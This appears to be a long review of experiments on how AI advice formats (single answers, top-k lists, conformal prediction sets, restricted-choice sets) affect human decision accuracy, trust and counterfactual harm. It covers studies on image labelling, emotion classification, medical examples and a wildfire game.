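A single answer can lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have left blank. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions the model nearly always got wrong, so the results can't be explained by people sensibly trusting a reliable tool.

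In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the wrong answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%.

One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When accuracy earned no money, average confidence was 29.6 without the model and 75.9 with it. People with the model got 10% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. Some people must therefore have given up correct answers that they would have reached alone, rather than just replacing "I don't know" with a wrong guess.

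In the fourth experiment, paying for accuracy helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, and they saw a reminder of this with every question. Among people who had the model, payment raised the share of questions declined from 2% to 8% and the share answered correctly from 11% to 16%. That still works out to an average loss of about 6 cents per question. Paid participants without the model declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, which works out to an average loss of about half a cent per question.

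Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only advice that was almost always wrong. They also showed no group a set, so their experiments don't show whether a set would have preserved people's doubts. A list of three colours might have reminded people that they didn't know the answer, or it might have made them feel they had to pick one. The experiments with sets don't settle this, because participants had to give a label every time.

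### More trust but equal accuracy

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, ran experiments with 120 people in all, but only 30 took part in the one that directly compared sets with single answers. Each participant in that experiment labelled 18 small photographs, choosing from 100 labels. Half saw the model's top label, and half saw a conformal set with a 90% coverage target.

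People given sets and people given only the top label both labelled 76% of the images correctly. On a ten-point scale, people with sets rated the advice as more useful (6.94 against 5.43) and trusted the model more (8.00 against 5.87). On the hardest third of the images, the gap in perceived usefulness was wider, but accuracy was 66% with sets and 64% with the top label. The paper's abstract says sets improve "human-AI team performance", which fits the ratings but not the accuracy results.

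With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. Babbar and colleagues also picked the 18 images so that the top label was wrong on six, and the set contained the right label on all six. Cresswell and colleagues object that hand-picked images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the stated coverage does not apply to them. The selection also favoured the sets, since a random sample would probably have included images where both the top label and the set were wrong. This makes it surprising that people with sets did no better.

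Babbar and colleagues suspected that large sets were part of the problem, so they also tested a system that gives no advice on some images. It learns from people's past labels which images a person is likely to get right, leaves some of those to the person, and calibrates its sets on the rest. Leaving a fifth of the images to people reduced the average size of the remaining sets from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

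In the experiment on this system, 60 people each labelled 15 images. One group saw ordinary sets for all 15. The other saw smaller sets for 12 images and no advice for the remaining three. The second group got 76% right, compared with 67% for the first. On the 12 images where both groups saw sets, the second group got 88% right and the first 81%, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

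On the other three images, the ordinary sets did not contain the right label, and people chose a label from the set 93% of the time. Judging from the overall scores, people who saw no advice on these images got roughly 28% right. A wrong set can mislead people about as badly as a wrong single answer. But the researchers had again picked the images, and they withheld advice only where the set was wrong. A real system would also withhold some good sets, so withholding advice would probably help less.

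### Variable sets against fixed lists

In 2024, Cresswell and colleagues ran a much larger trial and registered their main analyses in advance. They used the three tasks described earlier: identifying objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments and types of names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw top-3 lists and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the lists. Everyone had 20 practice cases and saw the correct answer after each decision. The photographs appeared for only 0.22 seconds, which made the objects harder to identify.

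The table gives the effects on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread between people. For emotions, an effect of 0.4 corresponds to 59.1% accuracy with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists.

| Task | Average set size | Sets against top-3 lists | Sets against no help | Top-3 lists against no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) |
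| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Conformal sets made people clearly faster only at classifying names, where the effect was 0.9 against both other groups. On the other two tasks, the differences in speed were not significant. A short list can save people from considering every label, but reading it and comparing it with their first impression also takes time.

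To test the effect of size, Cresswell and colleagues recruited another group for the emotions task and gave them sets from a less efficient method, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well with sets of a given size in both groups, but the less efficient method produced fewer single-label sets, which people used best.

The trial had no group that saw a single answer, so it did not directly compare sets with single answers. On the emotions task, the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time, so someone who always copied it would have beaten the average person with a set by about eight percentage points. The top label was also more accurate than people on names, where it was right 91.1% of the time. On objects, people in every group did better than the model's 83.3%. These figures cannot replace the missing group because nobody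 knows how often the participants would have followed a single answer.

Conformal sets also had their biggest advantage over top-3 lists when they contained only one label, which made the advice a single answer with a coverage figure. The trial is good evidence that a list should get shorter when the model is more certain, but it does not show that giving two labels is better than giving one.

### Easy and hard images

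In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) divided 600 volunteers equally among four groups, which received no advice, a single answer (the top label with its probability), a top-10 list with probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target and no probabilities. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels that they could search by keyword or browse in a tree of categories.

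Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary. The other 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added by software, so they differed from the images used for calibration. Half of each kind were easy for the model and half were hard. The researchers also balanced images with relatively small and relatively large sets.

Overall accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top-10 list and 66% with the set. These averages combine large differences that run in opposite directions for different kinds of image. The next table shows estimated accuracy for four kinds of image, with the share of displays that contained the right label in brackets.

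| Images | Average set size | Top label | Top-10 list | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 5.0 or 28.1 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

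On the easy corrupted images, every display contained the right label, so the extra labels and missing probabilities explain why accuracy was ten points lower with the set than with the top label. On ordinary images, the set included the right label for 60% of the set group's wrong answers. Long sets were especially hard to use on difficult ordinary images. Accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% when they averaged eight labels to 52.8% when they averaged 51.5.

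Sets had their clearest advantage on the hard corrupted images, where the top label was almost always wrong and seeing it lowered people's accuracy. On images with smaller sets, people without advice got 23.6% right, compared with 16.9% for people who saw the top label. On images with larger sets, people without advice got 52.2% right, compared with 40.9% for those who saw the top label. Sets avoided this harm, but on the images with larger sets they were no better than no advice.

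The best choice therefore depends on how common hard images are. On corrupted images, a set did about 10 percentage points worse than the top label when the image was easy and about 19 points better on average when it was hard. At those rates, sets do better overall if more than about a third of the images are hard. In the experiment, half were hard and three-quarters were corrupted. If the same model mostly labelled ordinary photographs, where its top label is right 82.5% of the time, the single answer would be more likely to be the better choice.

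There are two reasons to treat the advantage on hard images cautiously. Each combination of image type, difficulty and set size had only ten images, so a few odd photographs could affect the results. The sets also contained the right label unusually often. Corrupting the images removed the coverage guarantee, but coverage was still 90% on the hard images that people saw. Zhang and colleagues report that it was closer to 80% on other selections of corrupted images.

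People also used the displays differently. About 39% of the set group said they started by inspecting the predictions, compared with 17% of the top-label group. In the top-label group, 60% used the tree of categories to look for a better match, compared with about a quarter of people with longer lists. A single wrong label can be easy to reject, and the person then has to search for another. A long list gives people more options but may discourage them from looking beyond it.

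At the end, Zhang and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to use the same display for another round. The averages were $1.70 for the top label, $1.78 for the set and $1.84 for the top-10 list. The displays had raised average earnings by $0.86, $0.98 and $0.88 respectively. People overvalued all three, and they valued the top-10 list most even though the set had helped most. This is another reason not to treat the high ratings in Babbar and colleagues' experiment as evidence of better decisions.

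### Some groups of cases benefit more than others

An average gain from sets can also hide differences between the people the decisions are about. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, with 600 volunteers and three new tasks. The volunteers guessed occupations from photographs, occupations from written biographies, and emotions from voice recordings. The researchers compared results by the age of the person in the photograph, or by the gender of the person in the biography or recording.

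For each task, 50 people had no advice and 50 saw ordinary conformal sets with a 90% coverage target. Another 50 saw sets calibrated separately for each group so that every group had roughly the same coverage, which many researchers regard as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. The last 50 saw sets from a method that fixes the average set size.

The following table shows how each kind of conformal set changed the odds of a correct answer compared with no advice. A value of 1.37 means the odds were 37% higher, and a value below 1 means people did worse with the sets.

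| Task and group | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, middle age group | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings, women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings, men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

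Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. For the photographs, the model was most accurate on younger people, and ordinary sets covered their occupations more often. The method equalised coverage by adding labels to the sets for groups with low coverage and removing them from the sets for groups with high coverage. This reduced the largest gap in coverage from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6 but increased the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 labels to 3.16. The extra labels made the advice harder to use when judging photographs of people from groups on which the model was already less accurate.

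Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for similar set sizes across groups, or a similar share of one-label sets in each group. The results for individual groups are less certain than the overall pattern, and the apparent harm for older people and people of unknown age was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no single-answer condition, so it does not show whether single answers would have spread their benefits more evenly.

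In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended this work by replacing the human participants with language models. The models were given the same kinds of cases and sets and chose an answer, which made it cheap to test more methods. In one experiment, 60,000 answers cost about $1, while 30,000 answers in the human trial had cost £1,500 in payments to participants.

On the three tasks from the human trial, sets with equal coverage also helped the language models less equally across groups than ordinary sets did, but the size of the effect differed from that in people. With equal coverage, the sets raised the odds of a correct answer 28% more for one gender than for the other when people judged the recordings, and 79% more when a language model did. For biographies, the figures were 33% for people and 8.1% for a language model. The order of the two methods matched the human results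 on all three tasks, but this is fairly weak validation, since it would happen one time in eight by chance.

Across four tasks and five methods, Liu and colleagues found that benefits were more equal when set sizes were more similar, but less equal when coverage was more similar. They favour a method that clusters labels of similar difficulty and calibrates each cluster separately, without using age, gender or race. Another method, which limits set size, gave even more equal benefits on two tasks but improved accuracy less. Benefits can be equal because the advice helps everyone only a little, so a designer also has to consider how much it helps.

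### Several answers from a language model

A decision aid can offer alternatives by showing several of a language model's replies to the same question. These replies resemble a prediction set, but nobody has calibrated how often at least one is right. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After giving a first answer, each person read one, two or three short passages from an AI system. The researchers had edited each passage to name either the United Kingdom, the correct answer, or Germany.

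When the passages agreed, or there was only one, 54 of the 57 people (95%) who had first given a different answer switched to the one in the advice. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, 38 of 54 such people (70%) switched to the majority answer. People also rated the AI as less capable when its passages disagreed.

But disagreement did not clearly help people tell right advice from wrong. Among people who saw a two-to-one majority that contradicted their first answer, 71% switched when the majority was right and 69% switched when it was wrong. With consistent passages, both rates were 95%. The groups were small, but the results suggest that disagreement made people more cautious about both right and wrong advice. One participant explained their confidence in the wrong answer by saying that "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

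Lee and colleagues also tested how well people understood the information. Average scores were similar with consistent and inconsistent passages, but after adjusting for the number of correct passages and other factors, they found that inconsistency improved comprehension. The improvement appeared with two passages but not with three, perhaps because comparing three passages of up to 180 words each takes too much effort. The experiment used only one question, so this is weak evidence that two passages are generally better than three.

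In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), participants used interfaces that showed either one reply or ten, and some compared the replies and took consistency as a sign of accuracy. One said that ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation". This inference is reasonable if the model's errors vary from reply to reply, but misleading if the model repeats a common mistake it has learned. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, eight of nine people gave up the correct answer after reading three passages that agreed on the wrong one.

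Contradictions can have a similar effect within a single reply. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment using factual questions with two possible answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. A system may therefore be able to prompt some doubt without giving a list of answers. But it would be odd to add contradictions on purpose, and a muddled explanation could also make people distrust a correct answer.

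### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between these experiments arises because they compared sets with different alternatives. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, conformal sets beat top-3 lists because the sets could shrink to one label when the model was confident. Zhang and colleagues compared sets with a single answer, which already had that advantage on easy images, and their sets were often longer. Both results are consistent with the view that extra labels help only when the top label is likely to be wrong.

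How useful a set is also depends on the number of possible labels. Cresswell and colleagues used tasks with 10 or 20 labels, and their sets averaged fewer than three. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 labels, and some sets had more than 90. Reading 90 labels is hard work, but it can still be easier than searching through 1,000 when the photograph is almost unrecognisable. The same set would not be worth reading for someone who can see at once that the picture shows a dog.

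Nobody yet knows how much of the difference between sets and single answers comes from displaying probabilities. Zhang and colleagues displayed them with the top label and the top-10 list but not with the sets. People who saw a single label could use its probability to decide whether to accept it, as at 95%, or search for another, as at 20%. People with sets could use only the set's size and the order of its labels. On the easy corrupted images, the top-10 list beat the sets, even though the sets for half of those images averaged only five labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities made the list easier to use.

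An experiment that separates the two effects would need calibrated probabilities and at least four groups: a single label and a set, each with and without probabilities. The model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was well calibrated on ordinary images but not on the hard corrupted ones, so part of the sets' advantage may come from comparing them with poorly calibrated probabilities. Probabilities corrected for blurred images might have kept people from accepting a wrong top label just as well as the sets did.

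These experiments also don't test the situation in which decision theory most strongly supports sets. In all the labelling tasks, every wrong label counted equally, so the max-min rule could not help people choose within a set. A set could be more valuable when one of its labels is dangerous and a safe action is available, as with {benign, melanoma} and a biopsy. Zhang and colleagues measured how far people's labels were from the right one in the tree of categories, but that distance reflects similarity rather than harm.

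### What volunteers can show about experts

Researchers recruited nearly all the participants in these experiments from the general public through Prolific, a website for paid research. Babbar and colleagues call theirs "experts", but the task was to recognise everyday objects and animals. Such participants are useful for testing how the form of advice changes behaviour, because researchers can recruit hundreds of them and assign them to different displays. If ordinary readers overlook the right label in a list of 50, designers have good reason to worry that busy professionals will too.

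Experts seem less susceptible to wrong advice than laypeople, but still quite susceptible. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and Prolific volunteers on the same tutoring decisions. When participants saw only an AI label and it was wrong, the volunteers chose wrongly 75.5% of the time and the tutors 66.0%. Without any AI suggestion, the groups did not differ significantly. The volunteers' results therefore show the same kind of error as the tutors' but overstate how often tutors make it.

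The effect of expertise on sets is harder to predict. A dermatologist shown a set of five conditions may be able to dismiss three immediately, which would make a long set less of a burden than it is for a volunteer. But they may also have considered all five already, which would make the set less useful. The volunteers had little information beyond the photograph, text or recording and their general knowledge, whereas experts often know things that the model does not. Experiments with volunteers therefore provide little evidence about whether a set helps someone combine the model's evidence with their own.

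In both trials by Cresswell and colleagues, practice and immediate feedback let people learn how often the sets were right. They then chose from the sets about as often as the stated coverage justified. A doctor who seldom gets such quick feedback at work has much less chance to learn how far to trust a set.

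## Simulations and experiments that limit the person to the set

In every experiment in the previous section, people who received a set could still answer outside it. This is called free choice, and it leaves people to judge when the set is wrong. Under restricted choice, the person must pick a label from the set, so a doctor who receives "psoriasis or eczema" cannot enter "ringworm".

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed the restriction because people often misjudge when to trust an AI system, and may then do worse than they would alone. Because the doctor can't reject the set, they don't have to judge whether to trust it, but they still have to choose between psoriasis and eczema.

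### Accuracy is coverage times choice

A person who must answer from the set can be right only when the set contains the truth, so

accuracy = coverage × chance of choosing correctly when the set contains the truth

Suppose one system has 99% coverage but lists about ten conditions per patient, and doctors pick the right one 80% of the time when it is listed. Their accuracy is then 0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2%. A second system has 90% coverage and lists about two conditions, and doctors pick the right one 95% of the time when it is listed, so their accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The second system excludes the right diagnosis for ten times as many patients, but doctors using it diagnose more patients correctly.

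The person in effect works alone when the set contains every label, and the AI in effect decides alone when the set contains only the model's top label. The best setting is therefore at least as accurate, on average, as either the person or the AI, provided the designer can find it. It may not be more accurate than both, because it may be one of these two extremes. When the choice is restricted to a single answer, that answer is no longer advice, since the person can only confirm it.

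### Searching for the best coverage

With m calibration cases, split conformal prediction can produce only m different thresholds, so a computer can try them all. It is harder to predict how accurate a person would be with each one. Straitouri and colleagues predict this from a record of the answers people give without help, using the multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose between options. They assume that when a set removes some labels, people choose among the rest in the same proportions as before.

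Suppose that, for patients with psoriasis, a doctor working alone answers psoriasis 60% of the time, eczema 30%, ringworm 5% and drug reaction 5%. If the doctor must choose from the set {psoriasis, eczema}, the model predicts that they will be right 60/90 = 67% of the time. With {psoriasis, ringworm}, it predicts 60/65 = 92%. Both sets have two labels, but the second leads to more correct answers because it excludes eczema, the doctor's most common mistake.

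The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that removing ringworm from the list never changes the two-to-one ratio between psoriasis and eczema, but many experiments have found situations where people's choices don't work like this. The second is that the person's answer depends on the true label and the set but not on how hard the case is. Simulated people therefore don't make more mistakes on images that are hard for the classifier, whereas a badly blurred photograph would probably mislead both a real person and the classifier. This assumption probably makes the simulated gains larger than real ones would be.

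The next table gives the simulated accuracy on artificial tasks with ten labels, once the search has chosen the coverage.

| Person's accuracy alone | With a 50% accurate classifier | With a 70% accurate classifier | With a 90% accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

Straitouri and colleagues also simulated people labelling real photographs in ten categories, using a record of real people's unaided answers, so no real person used the system in either test. Unaided accuracy was 94.7%, and the three classifiers' accuracy ranged from 92.8% to 96.4%. Simulated accuracy rose to about 99% with restricted sets, compared with between 96.7% and 98.0% with the best top-k lists.

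More accurate people did best with higher coverage, and therefore larger sets, because a set that leaves out the correct answer does more harm to someone who would otherwise have chosen it. A single coverage target for a hospital's consultants and trainees is therefore unlikely to suit both groups.

To test the assumption about proportions, Straitouri and colleagues simulated people who switch to another wrong label when the list gets shorter. In the most extreme version, a set helped only when it contained the true label alone. The simulated people still gained on the photographs because the classifiers were accurate enough to produce many such sets, but the AI had made the decision in every case that contributed to the gain.

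### Leaving out the labels that people confuse

A conformal set always includes labels in the order the model ranks them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a set is not always the best one for a person who must choose from it. The paper's example has three labels, which could be the three skin conditions: psoriasis with probability 40%, eczema with 35% and ringworm with 25%. The doctor never confuses eczema with ringworm, but mistakes either one for psoriasis 40% of the time. When the patient has psoriasis, the doctor guesses at random.

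| Set | Psoriasis patients diagnosed correctly, of 40 | Eczema, of 35 | Ringworm, of 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {psoriasis} | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| {psoriasis, eczema} | 20 | 21 | 0 | 41 |
| all three | 13 | 21 | 15 | 49 |
| {eczema, ringworm} | 0 | 35 | 25 | 60 |

The last set gives the highest average accuracy, and no conformal set based on the model's ranking can match it because the last set leaves out the most likely label. It also guarantees a wrong diagnosis for every patient with psoriasis. De Toni and colleagues use the example to show that conformal sets can fall short, but it illustrates the problem with maximising average accuracy equally well. Dermatologists would be unlikely to accept a screen that hides the most likely diagnosis because doctors tend to overuse it.

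Finding the best set is also computationally hard. With 20 labels there are about a million possible sets, and with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a known hard problem about networks can be converted into it. Each label is a point, and a line joins two labels if the person never mistakes one for the other. When all labels are equally likely, the best set is the largest group in which every pair is joined, and no known method finds that group efficiently in every network. It is also hard to guarantee a set that is reasonably close to the best one.

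These results concern the worst case, and a simple greedy algorithm did as well as an exhaustive search in the simulations:

1. Rank the labels by the model's probability.
2. Take the top k labels and start with an empty set.
3. Add whichever of those labels most improves the person's predicted accuracy, and repeat until all k are in the set.
4. Do this for every k, and return the best set found at any point.

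Each round ends with the k most likely labels, so the greedy algorithm considers every set that conformal prediction could return from the same ranking. It therefore chooses a set that, by its own prediction, makes the person at least as accurate as any of those sets would. In one simulation, the greedy sets were larger overall than conformal sets but two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label people most often mistook for it. Set size is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a set is to use.

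Greedy sets improved only slightly on conformal sets in the more realistic task, which used photographs in 16 categories with four levels of added noise. At the highest noise level, simulated people were right 60.3% of the time alone, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with greedy sets. At the lowest, both kinds of set gave 95.7%. On artificial tasks, greedy sets gained between three and five percentage points for the least accurate simulated people. In all these tests, the algorithm had an exact model of how the simulated people chose. With real people, it would have to estimate that model, and a modest error could eliminate a one-point advantage.

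### Restricted against free choice

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports the main test with real people. In the experiment, 2,751 volunteers labelled 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories and gave 194,407 answers. People without help were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Under restricted choice, the screen listed only the labels in the set. Under free choice, it also had an "Other" option that let people pick any remaining label.

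The researchers could calculate accuracy at each coverage level because they showed people every set that the system could produce for each photograph. People were more accurate when their choice was restricted to the set, at every competitive coverage level. When a set was empty, people in both designs could choose any label. When the set contained the correct label, people did better with smaller sets, except on very easy photographs.

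De Toni and colleagues explain the result by noting that, in the free-choice condition, people found the right answer outside a wrong set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This comparison is not quite right, because some of those wrong answers were presumably other labels in the set, and restricting people to the set would not have prevented them. The relevant comparison is between how often people gained by leaving a wrong set and how often they lost by leaving a correct one. The overall accuracy figures imply that people lost more than they gained, but don't show why.

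Using photographs also favoured the restriction, because the volunteers knew nothing about each case beyond the image the classifier had processed, and on average they were less accurate than the classifier. A doctor who has examined the patient has better reasons to choose an answer outside the set. The experiment is good evidence that volunteers without extra information reject sets at the wrong times, but much weaker evidence that doctors should be limited to the set.

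Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found a way to choose the coverage without the multinomial logit model. Their method tries different thresholds while people work and learns from their answers. It assumes counterfactual monotonicity, which means that anyone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from a smaller set that still contained it.

Under this assumption, one answer can count as evidence about many thresholds. With 120 calibration photographs, the method needs about seven answers to get evidence about every threshold, whereas a standard method needs 120. The method found a more accurate setting than the earlier search based on simulated choices, which is a reason to distrust the details of those simulations. Nobody can check the assumption directly because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set at the same moment.

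### Limiting which actions a person can take

The same idea can apply to a series of decisions, where each one affects the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 volunteers played a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring tiles.

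An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning tile. The system let the player choose the best-scoring tile or any tile with a score close to it, and greyed out the rest. A parameter from 0 to 1 set how close the score had to be. At 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and near 0 the agent in effect made the choice. A small random adjustment to the scores made performance change smoothly with the parameter, so it was easier to search for the best value.

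At the best value, around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing without help and 2.31% better than the agent's. Players lost one point for each tile that caught fire, so roughly 30% fewer tiles caught fire than when people played without help.

The agent alone beat unaided people by a wide margin, so most of that improvement was possible without the player. The extra 2.31% was statistically significant, but the researchers appear to have picked the best parameter value from the same games used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that one toy game is limited evidence. Still, people who played much worse than the agent could improve on it when choosing among its better options.

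### When the restriction forces a mistake

The main objection to restricted choice is that it can force an error on someone who would have been right. If the doctor recognises ringworm and the set is {psoriasis, eczema}, they must give a diagnosis they believe is wrong. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) say a system causes counterfactual harm when a person who would have answered correctly alone answers wrongly when using it.

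Average accuracy hides this kind of harm. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 900 of 1,000 patients:

| | Set contains the truth (900) | Set misses the truth (100) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone is right | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Doctor limited to the set is right | 850 | 0 | 850 |

The restriction raises accuracy from 76% to 85%, but 40 patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly now get a wrong diagnosis. Counterfactual monotonicity assumes that anyone who would pick the correct label from all the labels would also pick it from a smaller set that contains it. Under this assumption, no other patients are harmed, so the harm is 4%, and a hospital can estimate it from doctors' unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

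A weaker assumption is that smaller sets containing the truth make a correct answer at least as likely on average, although a particular list may put some individuals off. Researchers can test this assumption in an experiment, but it gives only a range for the harm, here from 4% to 22%. The upper limit is higher because it adds the 180 cases where the set contains the truth but the doctor alone was wrong. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the limits is often large. Results from actual use would narrow it. In the table, doctors limited to the set choose wrongly from only 50 of the sets that contain the truth, so the restriction can have harmed at most 90 patients, or 9%.

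The designer can keep harm below a chosen limit with conformal risk control, a variant of conformal prediction. It requires past cases with both the true label and a person's unaided answer. For each threshold, the designer counts the past cases where the person was right but the set would have left out the truth, adds one for the new case, and divides by the total number of cases, including the new one. The designer can use any threshold that keeps this result within the limit. With 199 past cases and a 5% limit, at most nine past cases can be of this kind, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. Larger sets are safer by this measure because they exclude fewer right answers. The guarantee that harm stays below the limit relies on counterfactual monotonicity. Under the weaker assumption, the designer also has to limit the other term in the upper bound, which grows with the sets, so there may be no threshold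 that satisfies both conditions.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the noisy photographs with five classifiers, using people's unaided answers and the answers volunteers gave under restricted choice in the earlier experiment. Every threshold that removed any labels caused some harm. The most accurate settings harmed people in more than 1% of cases, so a designer who limits harm to 1% has to give up some accuracy.

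Whether that is a good exchange depends on how serious the mistakes are. The method counts all wrong answers equally, but a restriction that removes melanoma from a doctor's options can do far more harm than one that removes eczema. A 1% limit on harm could be met even if all the harm fell on patients with the most dangerous condition. Straitouri and colleagues suggest weighting errors by their consequences in future work, and warn that the harm could fall unevenly on different groups of people.

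Free choice can also cause counterfactual harm, because people often choose from a wrong set even when they could choose outside it, as in the experiment by Babbar and colleagues. A fair evaluation would therefore compare the harm caused by the restriction with the harm caused by misplaced trust, but these studies do not measure the two side by side.

### Sets that a person and an AI build together

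A less drastic approach lets the person propose labels before the AI removes any. In Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the person first lists the plausible answers. The AI then drops some of them and adds others, subject to two requirements:

- If the person's list contains the truth, the AI may drop it with probability at most ε.
- If the person's list misses the truth, the AI must add it with probability at least 1 − δ.

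They prove that the smallest sets meeting both requirements use two cutoffs on the probability of each label, one for labels the person listed and one for the rest. Suppose a doctor lists psoriasis and ringworm, and the model gives psoriasis 48%, eczema 43% and ringworm 9%. If the cutoff is 10% for listed labels and 40% for the others, the AI keeps psoriasis, drops ringworm and adds eczema. To find the cutoffs, the designer splits past cases by whether the person's list contained the correct label and runs the usual conformal calibration on each group.

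On the noisiest photographs, lists of the two labels that people chose most often covered 80.1% of cases. The joint sets covered 90.2% with an average of only 1.49 labels, while the AI alone needed 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. The AI could drop at most 5% of the correct labels that people had listed and had to recover 70% of those they had missed. (The paper's table gives the 0.70 as δ, but the coverage only fits if it is 1 − δ, since 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.)

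In a test on synthetic patient records, the size of the joint sets depended heavily on the model. A single most likely diagnosis stood in for the doctor's list and was right 71% of the time. Joint sets built with GPT-5 contained the right diagnosis in 91% of cases and averaged 1.59 diagnoses, while those built with the weaker GPT-4o averaged 2.84 diagnoses for 90% coverage. With either model, sets built by the AI alone had to be larger to reach similar coverage.

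These results show that a person's list contains information that can make a set smaller. They don't show that anyone decides better with the joint set, because the lists came from stored answers, a rule-based diagnostic system or artificial noise, and nobody then chose an answer from the joint sets. An ε of 5% limits how often the AI drops a correct label from the list, which is different from the share of final decisions that it makes wrong.

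In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to conversations and tested it with 50 volunteers over 1,000 trials. Each volunteer saw a cluttered picture for one second and estimated how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant that had analysed a noisier copy of the picture replied with its own set. The volunteer saw the picture again for half a second and revised the range, the AI updated its set, and the volunteer gave a final range. Volunteers could ignore the AI's set throughout.

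People's behaviour changes as they get used to the AI, so calibration on old cases would be unreliable. The method therefore adjusts its cutoffs after every case, including more labels after an error and slightly fewer otherwise. This keeps the error rate near its target however people behave, but only if someone reveals the right answer after each case. The guarantee is also weak at first. With a step size of 0.1, it allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 11 percentage points after 100 cases and by 1.1 points after 1,000.

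The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to three versions of the assistant. In the version with a 5% target for dropping correct answers, people who started with the right number in their range lost it 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included it and 35.3% of the time when it did not. In the version with a 30% target, people who started without the right number found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's set included it and in 6.4% when it did not.

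These comparisons probably overstate the AI's influence, because the AI is more likely to leave out the right number when a picture is hard, and people are more likely to change their minds about hard pictures anyway. Comparing people randomly assigned to different versions of the assistant gives better evidence. People lost the right number more often with the 30% target than with the 5% target, and they recovered it more often when the assistant had a stricter target for supplying missing answers. Like the experiments on single answers, these results indicate that an AI can make people abandon an answer without forbidding it, though there were only about 17 people per version.

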